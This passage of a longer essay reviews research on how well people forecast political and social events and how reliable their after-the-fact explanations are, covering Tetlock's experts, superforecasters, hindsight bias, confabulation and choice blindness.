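In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl examined two ways to predict whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. A professional can read a file of test scores and facts about the person's life and form an opinion, or a clerk can put the same information into an equation fitted to earlier cases. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods. In nearly all of them, the equation did at least as well as the professional.

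Forty years later, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 such studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and still judged the formula "almost invariably equal to or superior" to professional judgment. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and professionals in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

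The 10% gap between clinicians and formulas is not large, but the world's uncertainty cannot explain it, because both had the same facts. Some of the error in these studies came from the clinicians' own judgment, although Tversky warned people not to blame their minds for failures caused by an uncertain world. The gap exists partly because a formula always gives the same answer for the same file, while a clinician may not.

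An equation of this kind needs hundreds of similar cases with known outcomes. Nobody has records of hundreds of cases like Syria, so in politics governments and newspapers mostly rely on experts.

### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years studying how well experts forecast and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), 284 specialists gave him about 29,000 predictions on topics such as the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war between states.

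Collins describes the usual format of Tetlock's questions in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Each question had three possible answers, and the expert spread ten points among them. For example, a country's economic growth might be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The typical expert had a doctorate and 12 years' experience. Tetlock's lowest benchmark was an imaginary dart-throwing chimpanzee, equivalent to giving each answer a 33% chance.

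The experts did only slightly better than random guessing. They did slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same, and much worse than statistical models that forecast a quantity from its own recent values and those of related quantities. They were also overconfident. According to a review that appears on Iowa City Public Library's *Superforecasting* page, about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not. Experts did little better in their own fields than outside them.

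Psychology undergraduates at Berkeley also answered some of the questions, and they did worse than the chimp, a baseline that gives every answer the same probability. This is possible because someone who confidently picks the wrong answer loses more points than someone who spreads the probability evenly.

The better experts differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking, not in their politics, qualifications or access to secret information. Tetlock called the two groups "foxes" and "hedgehogs", names he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea everywhere and speak with great confidence. Foxes combine many small ideas and often say "however". Dan Gardner and Tetlock report in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that random guessing would have beaten the hedgehogs soundly, while the foxes beat random guessing and sometimes beat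 the rule of predicting more of the same.

Foxes were also better at learning. When an outcome surprised them, they changed their minds by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. But considering many detailed scenarios could make foxes less accurate. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then had them put a probability on each of many detailed routes to each answer. The foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09 instead of 1, and when they scaled the figures back down, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

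The average expert in Tetlock's work did beat chance, so he rightly rejects the popular summary that experts are no better than chimps. The more damaging result is that experts lost to the more-of-the-same rule, which requires no knowledge of politics.

### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's experts mostly worked alone, answered quickly and had little reason to try hard. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, started a forecasting tournament among five university groups, which let researchers see how much better people could do. Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, won.

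*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. Volunteers gave probabilities for 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. A question stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could change their forecasts at any time. All the volunteers had a bachelor's degree, almost two thirds had postgraduate training, and 83% were men, so they were not typical of the public.

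The researchers randomly assigned people to different conditions. Some received about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from a base rate, average the estimates they found in polls and models, and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, and others worked in online teams that shared news and criticised one another's reasoning. After the first year, the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, became the first superforecasters, and the researchers put them in five elite teams.

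The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. These scores add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so scores on a yes-or-no question range from 0 to 2, and answering 50% every time scores 0.50 instead of the 0.25 it would score if only one answer were counted.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
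| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training alone cut the error by 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and the two together by 28%. The superforecasters' error was about half that of people who worked alone without training, and they were as accurate in a question's first week as those people were in its last. The people who worked alone without training were educated volunteers with an interest in politics. Their error began at 0.46, which is hardly better than they would have got by answering 50% every time.

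All 60 superforecasters joined elite teams, so the experiment does not show how much of their lead came from talent and how much from working with other strong forecasters. Luck must have helped some of them into the top 2%, so their scores should have slipped a little the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters*, a later paper from the project, reports that the expected decline did not appear in either of two consecutive years. Working with strong teammates may have made up for any luck they lost.

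Researchers still dispute whether training and teamwork improve forecasts. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues reanalysed the tournament using a method from exam marking that estimates a person's ability separately from the difficulty of the questions. Volunteers had chosen which questions to answer and when, and picking easy questions or waiting for late news improves scores. Once the researchers accounted for these choices, the benefits of training and teamwork shrank, vanished or in some cases reversed.

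Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, replies that choosing questions and timing well are among the skills a good forecaster needs. She proposes a joint experiment where everyone forecasts the same events over the same period. Her reply is reasonable if the aim is useful forecasts, but the argument about intelligence depends on how well people judge a given question. Comparing forecasts from the same week of a question's forecasting period, as the table does, removes much of the advantage of waiting but not the advantage of picking easy questions.

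#### How the best forecasters work

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined who forecasts well, using more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people. Better forecasters scored higher on tests of cognitive ability and political knowledge, and they were more willing to look for evidence against their own views. Step 4 is worded weakly enough to be consistent with these findings.

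Forecasters' behaviour also mattered. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best single behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often someone updated a forecast. Superforecasters tended to treat their beliefs as guesses to test. They also made fine distinctions. Rounding their forecasts to the nearest 10% worsened their scores, so the difference between 60% and 64% carried information.

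Combining forecasts improved accuracy further. The project's most successful method averaged people's odds on a logarithmic scale, then usually moved the result further from 50%. Suppose several people each say 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. If they have all read the same article, the combined forecast should stay at about 70%. But if each has a different reason, the group has more evidence than any one member and should be more confident. Squaring the odds, for instance, gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. The project used earlier results to estimate how far to move the average, and it gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. Its combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time.

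*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää and colleagues, 2020) separates three sources of forecasting error: bias, a consistent lean in one direction; failure to extract information from the evidence; and noise, or random scatter, as when two people read the same report and estimate 30% and 60% for no good reason. The paper found that training, teamwork and selection all improved forecasts partly by reducing noise. A good deal of poor forecasting can therefore be corrected without new information about the world.

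### Social trends and individual lives

Knowing a lot about how societies work seems to help forecasters less than one might hope. Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, gave teams of social scientists historical data on topics such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States, and asked them to forecast each month of the following year. In the first tournament 86 teams made 359 forecasts, and in the second, six months later, 120 teams made 546. On average they did no better than simple statistical models, such as assuming that the past average would continue, or than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had studied the subject, used simpler models and relied on past data. The first year of the Covid-19 pandemic may have made forecasting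 unusually hard, but the simple models were forecasting the same period.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, Salganik and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on individual lives. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth, collecting thousands of facts about each. The organisers gave 160 teams the data up to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Interviewers had already recorded the answers, so strictly this was postdiction.

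The organisers scored the teams on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for every family. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model using four facts about each family did almost as well. Most teams used machine learning, so the results are weak evidence about unaided judgment. They suggest that the collected facts left out much of what determines how people's lives turn out, and they leave open how much anybody could have predicted.

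### Forecasting one's own work

Even when forecasting their own work, people tend to underestimate how long it will take, a tendency Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in the 1970s. In a 1994 study, psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students guessed 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, and only about 30% finished in the time they had predicted. When asked how long it would take if everything went as badly as possible, they guessed 48.6 days on average, which was still too short.

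Giving probabilities did not help much. In another study, students named the date by which they were 99% sure of finishing an academic project, but only 45% finished by then. Canadian taxpayers posted their returns about a week later than they had predicted. They remembered being late in earlier years, which gave them a good base rate, but expected this year to be different. The error seems to depend on whose plans are involved, because people who estimate someone else's completion time tend to be too pessimistic.

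### What people anticipate well

Despite these failures, a large body of evidence shows that people make some predictions so easily that they seldom notice them. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, revealing the right answer after each mistake. The person guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly, or 69%. Random guessing among the 27 possibilities, the letters and a space, would have got about 4% right. Most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in several ways.

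Conversation requires the same kind of prediction, done quickly. Stivers and colleagues (2009) timed answers to questions in ten languages and found an average gap of about a fifth of a second between speakers. Preparing to say even a single word takes about three times as long. Listeners must therefore start planning a reply while the other person is still talking, which means guessing how the sentence will end and roughly when.

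The brain also predicts the body's own movements. Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999) had people move a lever with one hand while a robot copied the movement by stroking a piece of foam across the other palm. The stroke tickled less than one the robot made by itself, because the brain had largely cancelled a sensation it expected. The touch tickled more when the researchers delayed the robot by a tenth of a second, and more still with longer delays of up to three tenths. So the brain's prediction was timed precisely enough for a tenth of a second to matter.

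People deal with moving objects partly by predicting where they will go and partly by methods that avoid the need to predict. Land and McLeod (2000) recorded the eye movements of cricket batsmen and found that they look at the spot where the ball will bounce before it gets there. McLeod and Dienes (1996) found that fielders running for a high catch adjust their speed to keep the ball rising in their view in a particular way, which brings them to the right place without their having to work out where that is.

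The evidence on familiar people is more mixed. Thornton and Tamir (2017) compared people's guesses about which emotions tend to follow which with records of what others had felt from one moment to the next, and found the guesses highly accurate. However, Swann and Gill (1997) found that as relationships went on, couples grew more confident about what their partners thought without becoming more accurate. It is easier to know that your neighbour leaves at eight each morning than to know how they would answer a questionnaire, and people don't ordinarily find out whether guesses of the second kind are right.

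### Why people do well at one and badly at the other

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) to work out why Kahneman's research had found errors of judgment while Klein's had found firefighters and nurses making excellent snap decisions. They agreed that people can trust a skilled intuition when the situation contains reliable clues to what will happen and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A nurse on a ward for premature babies repeatedly sees the signs of infection and learns within a day or two whether she was right. Stock pickers and political pundits get neither reliable clues nor prompt feedback.

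Listening to speech meets both conditions almost perfectly. Someone who guesses the next word does so thousands of times a day from infancy, and finds out within a second whether each guess was right. By contrast, a person who follows coups may see a few dozen in a career, each different, and may argue for years about their causes.

A short horizon also lets people correct errors before they grow. A driver who steers slightly wrong sees the car drift and adjusts. Someone who predicts in January who will be governing in December can make such corrections only by returning to the question during the year, as superforecasters do, which turns one long forecast into a series of shorter ones.

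Weather is chaotic, but weather forecasters give explicit probabilities and see the result the next day. Gardner and Tetlock rank them, along with professional bridge players, among the best calibrated of the professions that researchers have studied. Their accuracy still fades after a few days, so good feedback teaches forecasters how much they know but doesn't remove the limits on what they can predict.

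People, unlike clouds, can respond to forecasts, and they also try to predict one another. Gardner and Tetlock describe an Egyptian in 2011 who wants to join the protests in Cairo. If few others go, the police may arrest and torture those who do. If everyone goes, there is safety in numbers, unless the size of the crowd makes the government desperate enough to shoot. Each person's choice depends on guesses about everyone else's, so a rumour can quickly change many people's decisions. James Clapper, then US director of national intelligence, told Congress that analysts had known about the conditions for unrest in Tunisia and Egypt. Those conditions had existed for years, and knowing about them did not let anyone predict which day unrest would break out.

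These four differences do not explain everything. The families in the Fragile Families Challenge were not trying to outguess one another, yet the teams still predicted their lives poorly. The planning fallacy is even harder to explain this way. The taxpayers did the same task every year, got a clear result and accurately remembered being late, but their forecasts were still wrong. Feedback helps only people who use it, and they may not use it when each new plan feels like a special case.

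### Poorly compared with what?

Most of the evidence that people forecast poorly comes from questions chosen because their answers were in doubt. The economist Bryan Caplan raised this objection to Tetlock's study in two posts, Econlib (2005) and Econlib (2007). Tetlock had avoided questions his experts would consider "dumb", but experts agree on those questions and are usually right. His answer categories also made random guessing look better than it is. Someone who guesses at random among three sensible ranges for economic growth will be right a third of the time, but someone who guesses among all numbers might predict growth of a million per cent.

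Forecasting scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. Suppose a journalist answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about next year. Fifty are hard enough for a tournament, and she averages a Brier score of 0.20 on them, on the ordinary scale from 0 to 1. The other 950 resemble "Will Norway invade Sweden?", and she averages 0.001. Her overall score is 0.011, which is superb, but it doesn't make her a better forecaster than someone who scores 0.20 in a tournament, because most of her questions were much easier.

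Stories about surprises are selected more strictly, because an event that most people saw coming would never get onto a list of the year's great shocks. Gardner and Tetlock point out that *The Economist*'s preview of 2011 missed the Arab uprisings, the Japanese earthquake and tsunami, and the killing of Osama bin Laden. Similarly, people remember the failure to forecast Assad's fall more readily than the many correct forecasts that other governments would survive December 2024.

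Caplan's objection is strong against the comparison with chance but much weaker against simple extrapolation. Adding easy questions widens the gap between people and random guessing, which does no better on easy questions than on hard ones. It does little to widen the gap with a rule that predicts no change, because that rule also gets the easy questions right.

Tetlock has since found a case where specialists did beat such rules. Most of his original questions had answers within five years, but in 1988 and 1997 he also asked small groups to forecast 10 and 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in 2022 and published the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). One set of questions asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and another asked which would have their borders change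 or a region secede. The table gives average Brier scores on the ordinary scale over all three horizons. Its second row shows roughly the score of someone who knew in advance how often such changes would happen, but not where.

| Forecaster | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 50% to everything | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Knows only the overall rate of change | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Non-specialists | 0.057 | 0.092 |
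| Specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |

Everyone did much better than a forecaster who always answers 50%, mainly because most countries neither build a bomb nor break up. The second row is a much harder baseline, since no one in 1997 could have known the rate, but people still beat it. Knowledge of nuclear weapons helped a great deal, while knowledge of border disputes did not help at all. The samples were small (13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997), and the researchers hand-picked the countries, which affects the scores. Including an easy question, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear weapon, would have raised everyone's score.

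Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, and 2.5 times as fast for borders as for bombs. Tetlock and colleagues also cite a well-established tendency to underestimate how quickly risk adds up over time. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, not the 1% someone would get by applying the yearly figure to the whole century.

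Experts beat chance even on questions chosen to be hard, and most people would do extremely well across all the questions one could ask. People also predict well when they follow speech and control their own bodies. So "people forecast poorly" is false if it means that people know nothing about the future or that they are bad at prediction in general.

The evidence supports a narrower version of step 2. On uncertain questions about politics and society, months or years ahead, most people working alone do little or no better than they would by always predicting that things will go on as they are, and they are more confident than their record justifies. This is partly because the events are hard to predict and partly because of how people forecast, since formulas beat professionals who had the same files, and superforecasters, who are also people, made about half the error of untrained volunteers.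 Step 2 therefore describes the typical person, not the limits of human ability.

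## How reliable are explanations given after the fact?

Step 3 of the argument is that people explain outcomes well once they know them. A Brier score measures a forecaster's accuracy, but nobody has a similar score for explanations of Assad's fall, and a false explanation of a single event can sound as good as a true one. Psychologists test explanations by setting up cases where they know something the explainer doesn't, such as the real cause of a choice.

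### What knowing the outcome does to judgment

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported the classic experiments on this question in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). He gave students in Israel a short passage about a war few of them knew anything about, the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they fought bravely on mountain ground that suited them. The British commanders were used to war in the plains, and their troops suffered from extremes of heat and cold.

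The students judged from the passage how likely each of four endings had been. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence that presented a different ending as true, so three of those groups were given a false ending. The table shows the average probabilities for one set of 100 students.

| Ending | Students who did not know the ending | Students told that this was the ending |
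|---|---|---|
| British victory (what really happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The students thought an ending was more likely if they had read that it happened. Fischhoff repeated the experiment with other students and other events, including a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, students rated the reported ending as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

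The ending students read also affected which facts they thought mattered. In a second set of students, those who read that the British won gave an average relevance rating of 5.78 out of 7 to the statement that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats. Those who read that the Gurkhas won gave it 4.11. Students given a false ending therefore found support for it in the passage, much as those given the true ending did.

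People can be right to give an outcome a higher probability after hearing that it happened. Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth illustrate this with an urn that holds an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Suppose every mixture was equally likely at first, and four draws, with the ball returned each time, have produced two reds and two blues. The chance of blue on the next draw is 50%. If that ball is blue, the estimated chance of drawing blue again rises to 4/7, or about 57%, because the draw is evidence about what the urn contains. Similarly, a reader might learn something about mountain warfare from news of a Gurkha victory.

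To separate this kind of learning from error, Fischhoff ran a second experiment in which he told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Someone who had merely learned from the outcome should be able to set it aside, but the reported ending still gained 9.2 points on average, hardly less than before. A third group had to guess how students who did not know the ending had answered, and the gain was 8.7 points. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was after learning it.

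People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to give probabilities for 15 possible results of each of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao Zedong or an agreement on a joint space programme. Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to recall those probabilities. About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened (67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months). For events they thought had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be due to chance.

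#### How large and how robust the bias is

Hindsight bias is one of the most studied errors of judgment. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) counts more than 800 papers, with evidence from labour disputes, terrorist attacks and medical diagnoses. On average the bias is moderate or small. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a mean effect of *d* = 0.39, where *d* is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35. It estimated that hindsight would change the decisions of at most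 7% to 27% of people, depending on the task.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled every comparison. The other failure is from 2024. Both looked at depressive symptoms and their summaries are worded almost identically, so they may share data. Chen and colleagues also repeated a related experiment with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40, close to the meta-analysis. The bias is probably real, but stories that participants don't care about may be an unreliable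 way to produce it.

The bias may also be easier to undo than Fischhoff's second experiment implies. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, asked 90 volunteers to read short scenarios and assign a percentage to each outcome. People who knew the outcome gave it 58.9% on average, compared with 49.8% for people who did not. The researchers then removed the outcome from the scenario and asked the first group again, and the average fell to 49.2%. So people could set the outcome aside when the wording of the task made clear that they should. Two weeks later, their answers followed whichever judgment they had given last.

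Some outcomes even make people think that events were harder to foresee. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them than before, although their memory of what they had expected still shifted towards what had happened. Similarly, many analysts readily said that the collapse in Syria had surprised them. But someone who honestly says that nobody saw an event coming can still pick out the facts that fit the outcome when explaining it, as the students did with the Gurkha passage.

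### Explaining one's own choices

People can be wrong about why they did something, even though they have access to thoughts nobody else can see. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and then why. The four pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

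Nisbett and Wilson think that people who are asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than looking up a record of what went on in their minds. In another of their experiments, which supports this, students read a harrowing extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no difference to how moving they found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said that it had added to the effect. Other students, who read the extract without it, predicted that it would have almost exactly the same influence, so the readers' reports about their own feelings were no more accurate than an outsider's guess.

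Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations where people would be wrong. They also acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy paper about the stockings, objects that introspection gives access only to the deciding itself, not to causes of the decision such as the stockings' position on the table. This may defend introspection, but it does little to support step 3, because anyone who explains an outcome is making a claim about causes.

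More recent evidence suggests that people can have more insight into their own decisions. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose between options that differed in several ways, such as homes to rent, and then describe how they had chosen. The researchers inferred from the choices which process each person had used. Accuracy varied a great deal, but many people were highly accurate, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. This is compatible with the earlier result, because people can often report which features they weighed while missing influences they would never suspect. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people's reports to be right when the true cause was noticeable and plausible.

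In a Swedish experiment, people explained choices they had not made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face. For some pairs, the experimenter then used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% including those they mentioned later. In the other cases, they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected, and some praised features that only the wrong face had. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the explanations of real choices. The researchers called this effect choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010) reports the same effect for jam and tea, with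 shoppers detecting no more than a third of the swaps.

Critics doubt that the participants failed to notice the swaps. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* used pupil measurements to conclude that many people notice the swap, whether or not they say so. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, altered people's ratings of faces instead of swapping the faces. Participants missed nearly 41% of the changes, but when later asked to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered one in only 3% of cases. Some participants were probably being polite or going along with the experimenter. If so, the experiments show less about how well people know their own preferences, but they still show that people can invent a reason on the spot and make it sound real.

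Politeness is less likely to explain the answers of Michael Gazzaniga's split-brain patients. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains to control severe epilepsy. In the 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of them, known as P.S., two pictures at once. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw, and the right half saw a snowy scene. From a set of cards, his right hand picked a chicken and his left hand, which the right half of the brain controls, picked a shovel. When asked why, P.S. replied without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain had no access to the real reason for picking the shovel, which was the snow, so it made up one that fitted what it had seen. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half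 of everyone's brain contains an "interpreter" that constantly makes up explanations in this way. A few patients with unusual brains are limited evidence for a claim about everyone, but the stocking experiment makes it easier to believe.

Psychologists call these sincere but invented accounts *confabulation*. In all these cases, an outsider knew the true cause and could catch the mistake. In ordinary life there is usually no such observer, so a confabulated reason goes uncorrected.

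### Thinking one understands

People can overestimate how well they understand even everyday objects. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then asked them to explain fully, step by step, how a few of these worked and to rate their understanding again. The second ratings were clearly lower, because people had found gaps in their understanding while trying to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

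The illusion was much weaker for facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking a dish, and the plots of films. Someone trying to recall a capital city knows straight away whether it has come to mind. But people can see a toilet's handle and water and have a rough idea of what connects them, and they mistake seeing these parts for being able to explain how the toilet works.

Explanations of public events combine knowledge of what happened with knowledge of the mechanisms that caused it. A reader who followed the Syrian war in the news may know that Aleppo fell, then Hama, then Homs. Knowing this sequence can make the reader feel they also know why soldiers at Homs left their posts.

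### Explanations that would fit the opposite result

During the Second World War, researchers surveyed more than half a million American soldiers. In a 1949 review of their findings, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld addressed the complaint that such research only confirms what everyone knows. He listed several findings, each with the remark a bored reader might make about it, then revealed that every one was the opposite of what the surveys had found. The first two columns below paraphrase Lazarsfeld. The explanations in the last column are invented to show how easy it is to explain the true findings.

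| Reported finding | Why it seems obvious | What the surveys found | Why that seems obvious too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-educated men had more neurotic symptoms | Intellectuals are less stable than ordinary people | Less-educated men had more | Education helps people cope with strange situations |
| Men from the country were in better spirits than men from cities | They were used to hardship | City men were in better spirits | They were used to crowds and to taking orders |
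| Men were keener to go home during the fighting than after Germany surrendered | Nobody wants to be killed | They were keener after the surrender | While the war lasted, there was a job to finish |

Lazarsfeld pointed out that if he had given the real results first, readers would have called those obvious too. Some of the explanations are probably true, such as that country men were more used to hardship. But we can find a general truth like this to explain almost any result, because there is always another that points the other way, and we can't tell from either one which is stronger. By David Deutsch's standard, these are poor explanations because they would need little change to fit a different result.

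Newspapers explain the stock market's movements after the fact every day. In *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1989), the economists David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers tried to measure how much of that movement news could explain. They first compared monthly American share prices with figures such as industrial output, inflation and interest rates, and found it hard to explain more than about a third of the variation. They then looked at days with major political and military news, when the market moved by about 1.5%, compared with about 0.6% on a typical day. Such news mattered, but less than one might expect.

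Cutler and colleagues listed the 50 largest one-day movements in US share prices since the Second World War, with the reasons the *New York Times* printed the next day. On many of those days they could find no major news. When shares fell by 6.7% on 3 September 1946, the newspaper could find "no basic reason". When they fell by about 20% on 19 October 1987, it cited worries about the dollar and the trade deficit that investors had held for some time.

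The price movements may still have had causes. Traders may have acted on information that never reached a newspaper, or sold simply because others were selling. Jacob Boudoukh and colleagues (2013) used software to sort company news by type and tone, and found a closer link between news and individual share prices than earlier studies had. But the explanations printed in newspapers are still suspect, for the same reason as the remarks about soldiers. Worry about the trade deficit would have explained a 2% fall equally well, and the newspaper could have left it out on a day when prices rose.

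### How explaining something changes what people believe

Explaining an outcome can make it seem more likely even when it never happened. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and colleagues (1977) gave people the case history of a psychiatric patient and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide or a campaign for political office. Some participants thought the event was real until the researchers told them otherwise, while others knew from the start that it was hypothetical. Both groups later judged the event more likely than people who had not explained it did. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll found that just asking people to imagine a win for Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter raised their estimate of that candidate's chances.

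This is partly why step 3 is easy to believe. Someone who has worked out why Assad fell has also, without noticing, gained a reason to think his fall was likely, which makes the explanation look more complete than it is. In the third of the 1975 experiments, students who knew an ending also gave more reasons for their judgments than students who did not know it.

One remedy is to consider the opposite outcome too. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one favouring each side. Participants told to be fair and unbiased still found the study they agreed with more convincing, and came away with stronger views. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the same methods the same way if the results had been reversed. That instruction removed the effect.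 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found that hindsight bias also shrank when people thought about how the opposite result might have come about.

The remedy has limits. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) asked people to list either two or ten ways the Gurkha war could have ended differently. Listing ten was difficult, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the real ending had been inevitable, so their hindsight bias grew. Across the studies that Guilbault and colleagues combined, attempts to reduce the bias did not lower it on average, though they included many methods, some of them known to be weak. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it.

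Explaining also usually improves learning. Michelene Chi and colleagues (1994) asked 13- and 14-year-olds to read a text about blood circulation. Those who had to explain each line to themselves learned more than those who read the text twice. A meta-analysis by Kiran Bisra and colleagues (2018) found a moderate benefit of about 0.55, measured on the same scale as the hindsight effects.

Joseph Jay Williams and Tania Lombrozo (2010) showed people eight drawings of alien robots of two kinds. Body shape correctly sorted six of the eight, while a less obvious difference in the feet sorted all of them. People who had to explain why each robot belonged to its kind were more likely to discover the rule about feet than people who described the robots or thought aloud. Trying to explain seems to make people look for a pattern that covers every case.

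The same habit does harm when no pattern fits every case. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder gave people examples in which the obvious pattern had exceptions, so getting everything right required learning the exceptions individually. The people who explained the examples did worse, because they kept applying the pattern to cases it didn't fit. Political patterns often have exceptions too. A student of the Arab uprisings might explain the fall of governments in Tunisia and Egypt by youth unemployment and high food prices, but other countries had both and their governments survived.

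Fischhoff feared a more general problem. If the past seems less surprising than it was, people have little reason to change the beliefs that failed to predict it. He may be right, but Silverstein (2025) notes in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence* that nobody seemed to have shown directly that hindsight bias makes people more confident in later judgments, though psychologists had long suspected it.

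### Where explanation after the fact works

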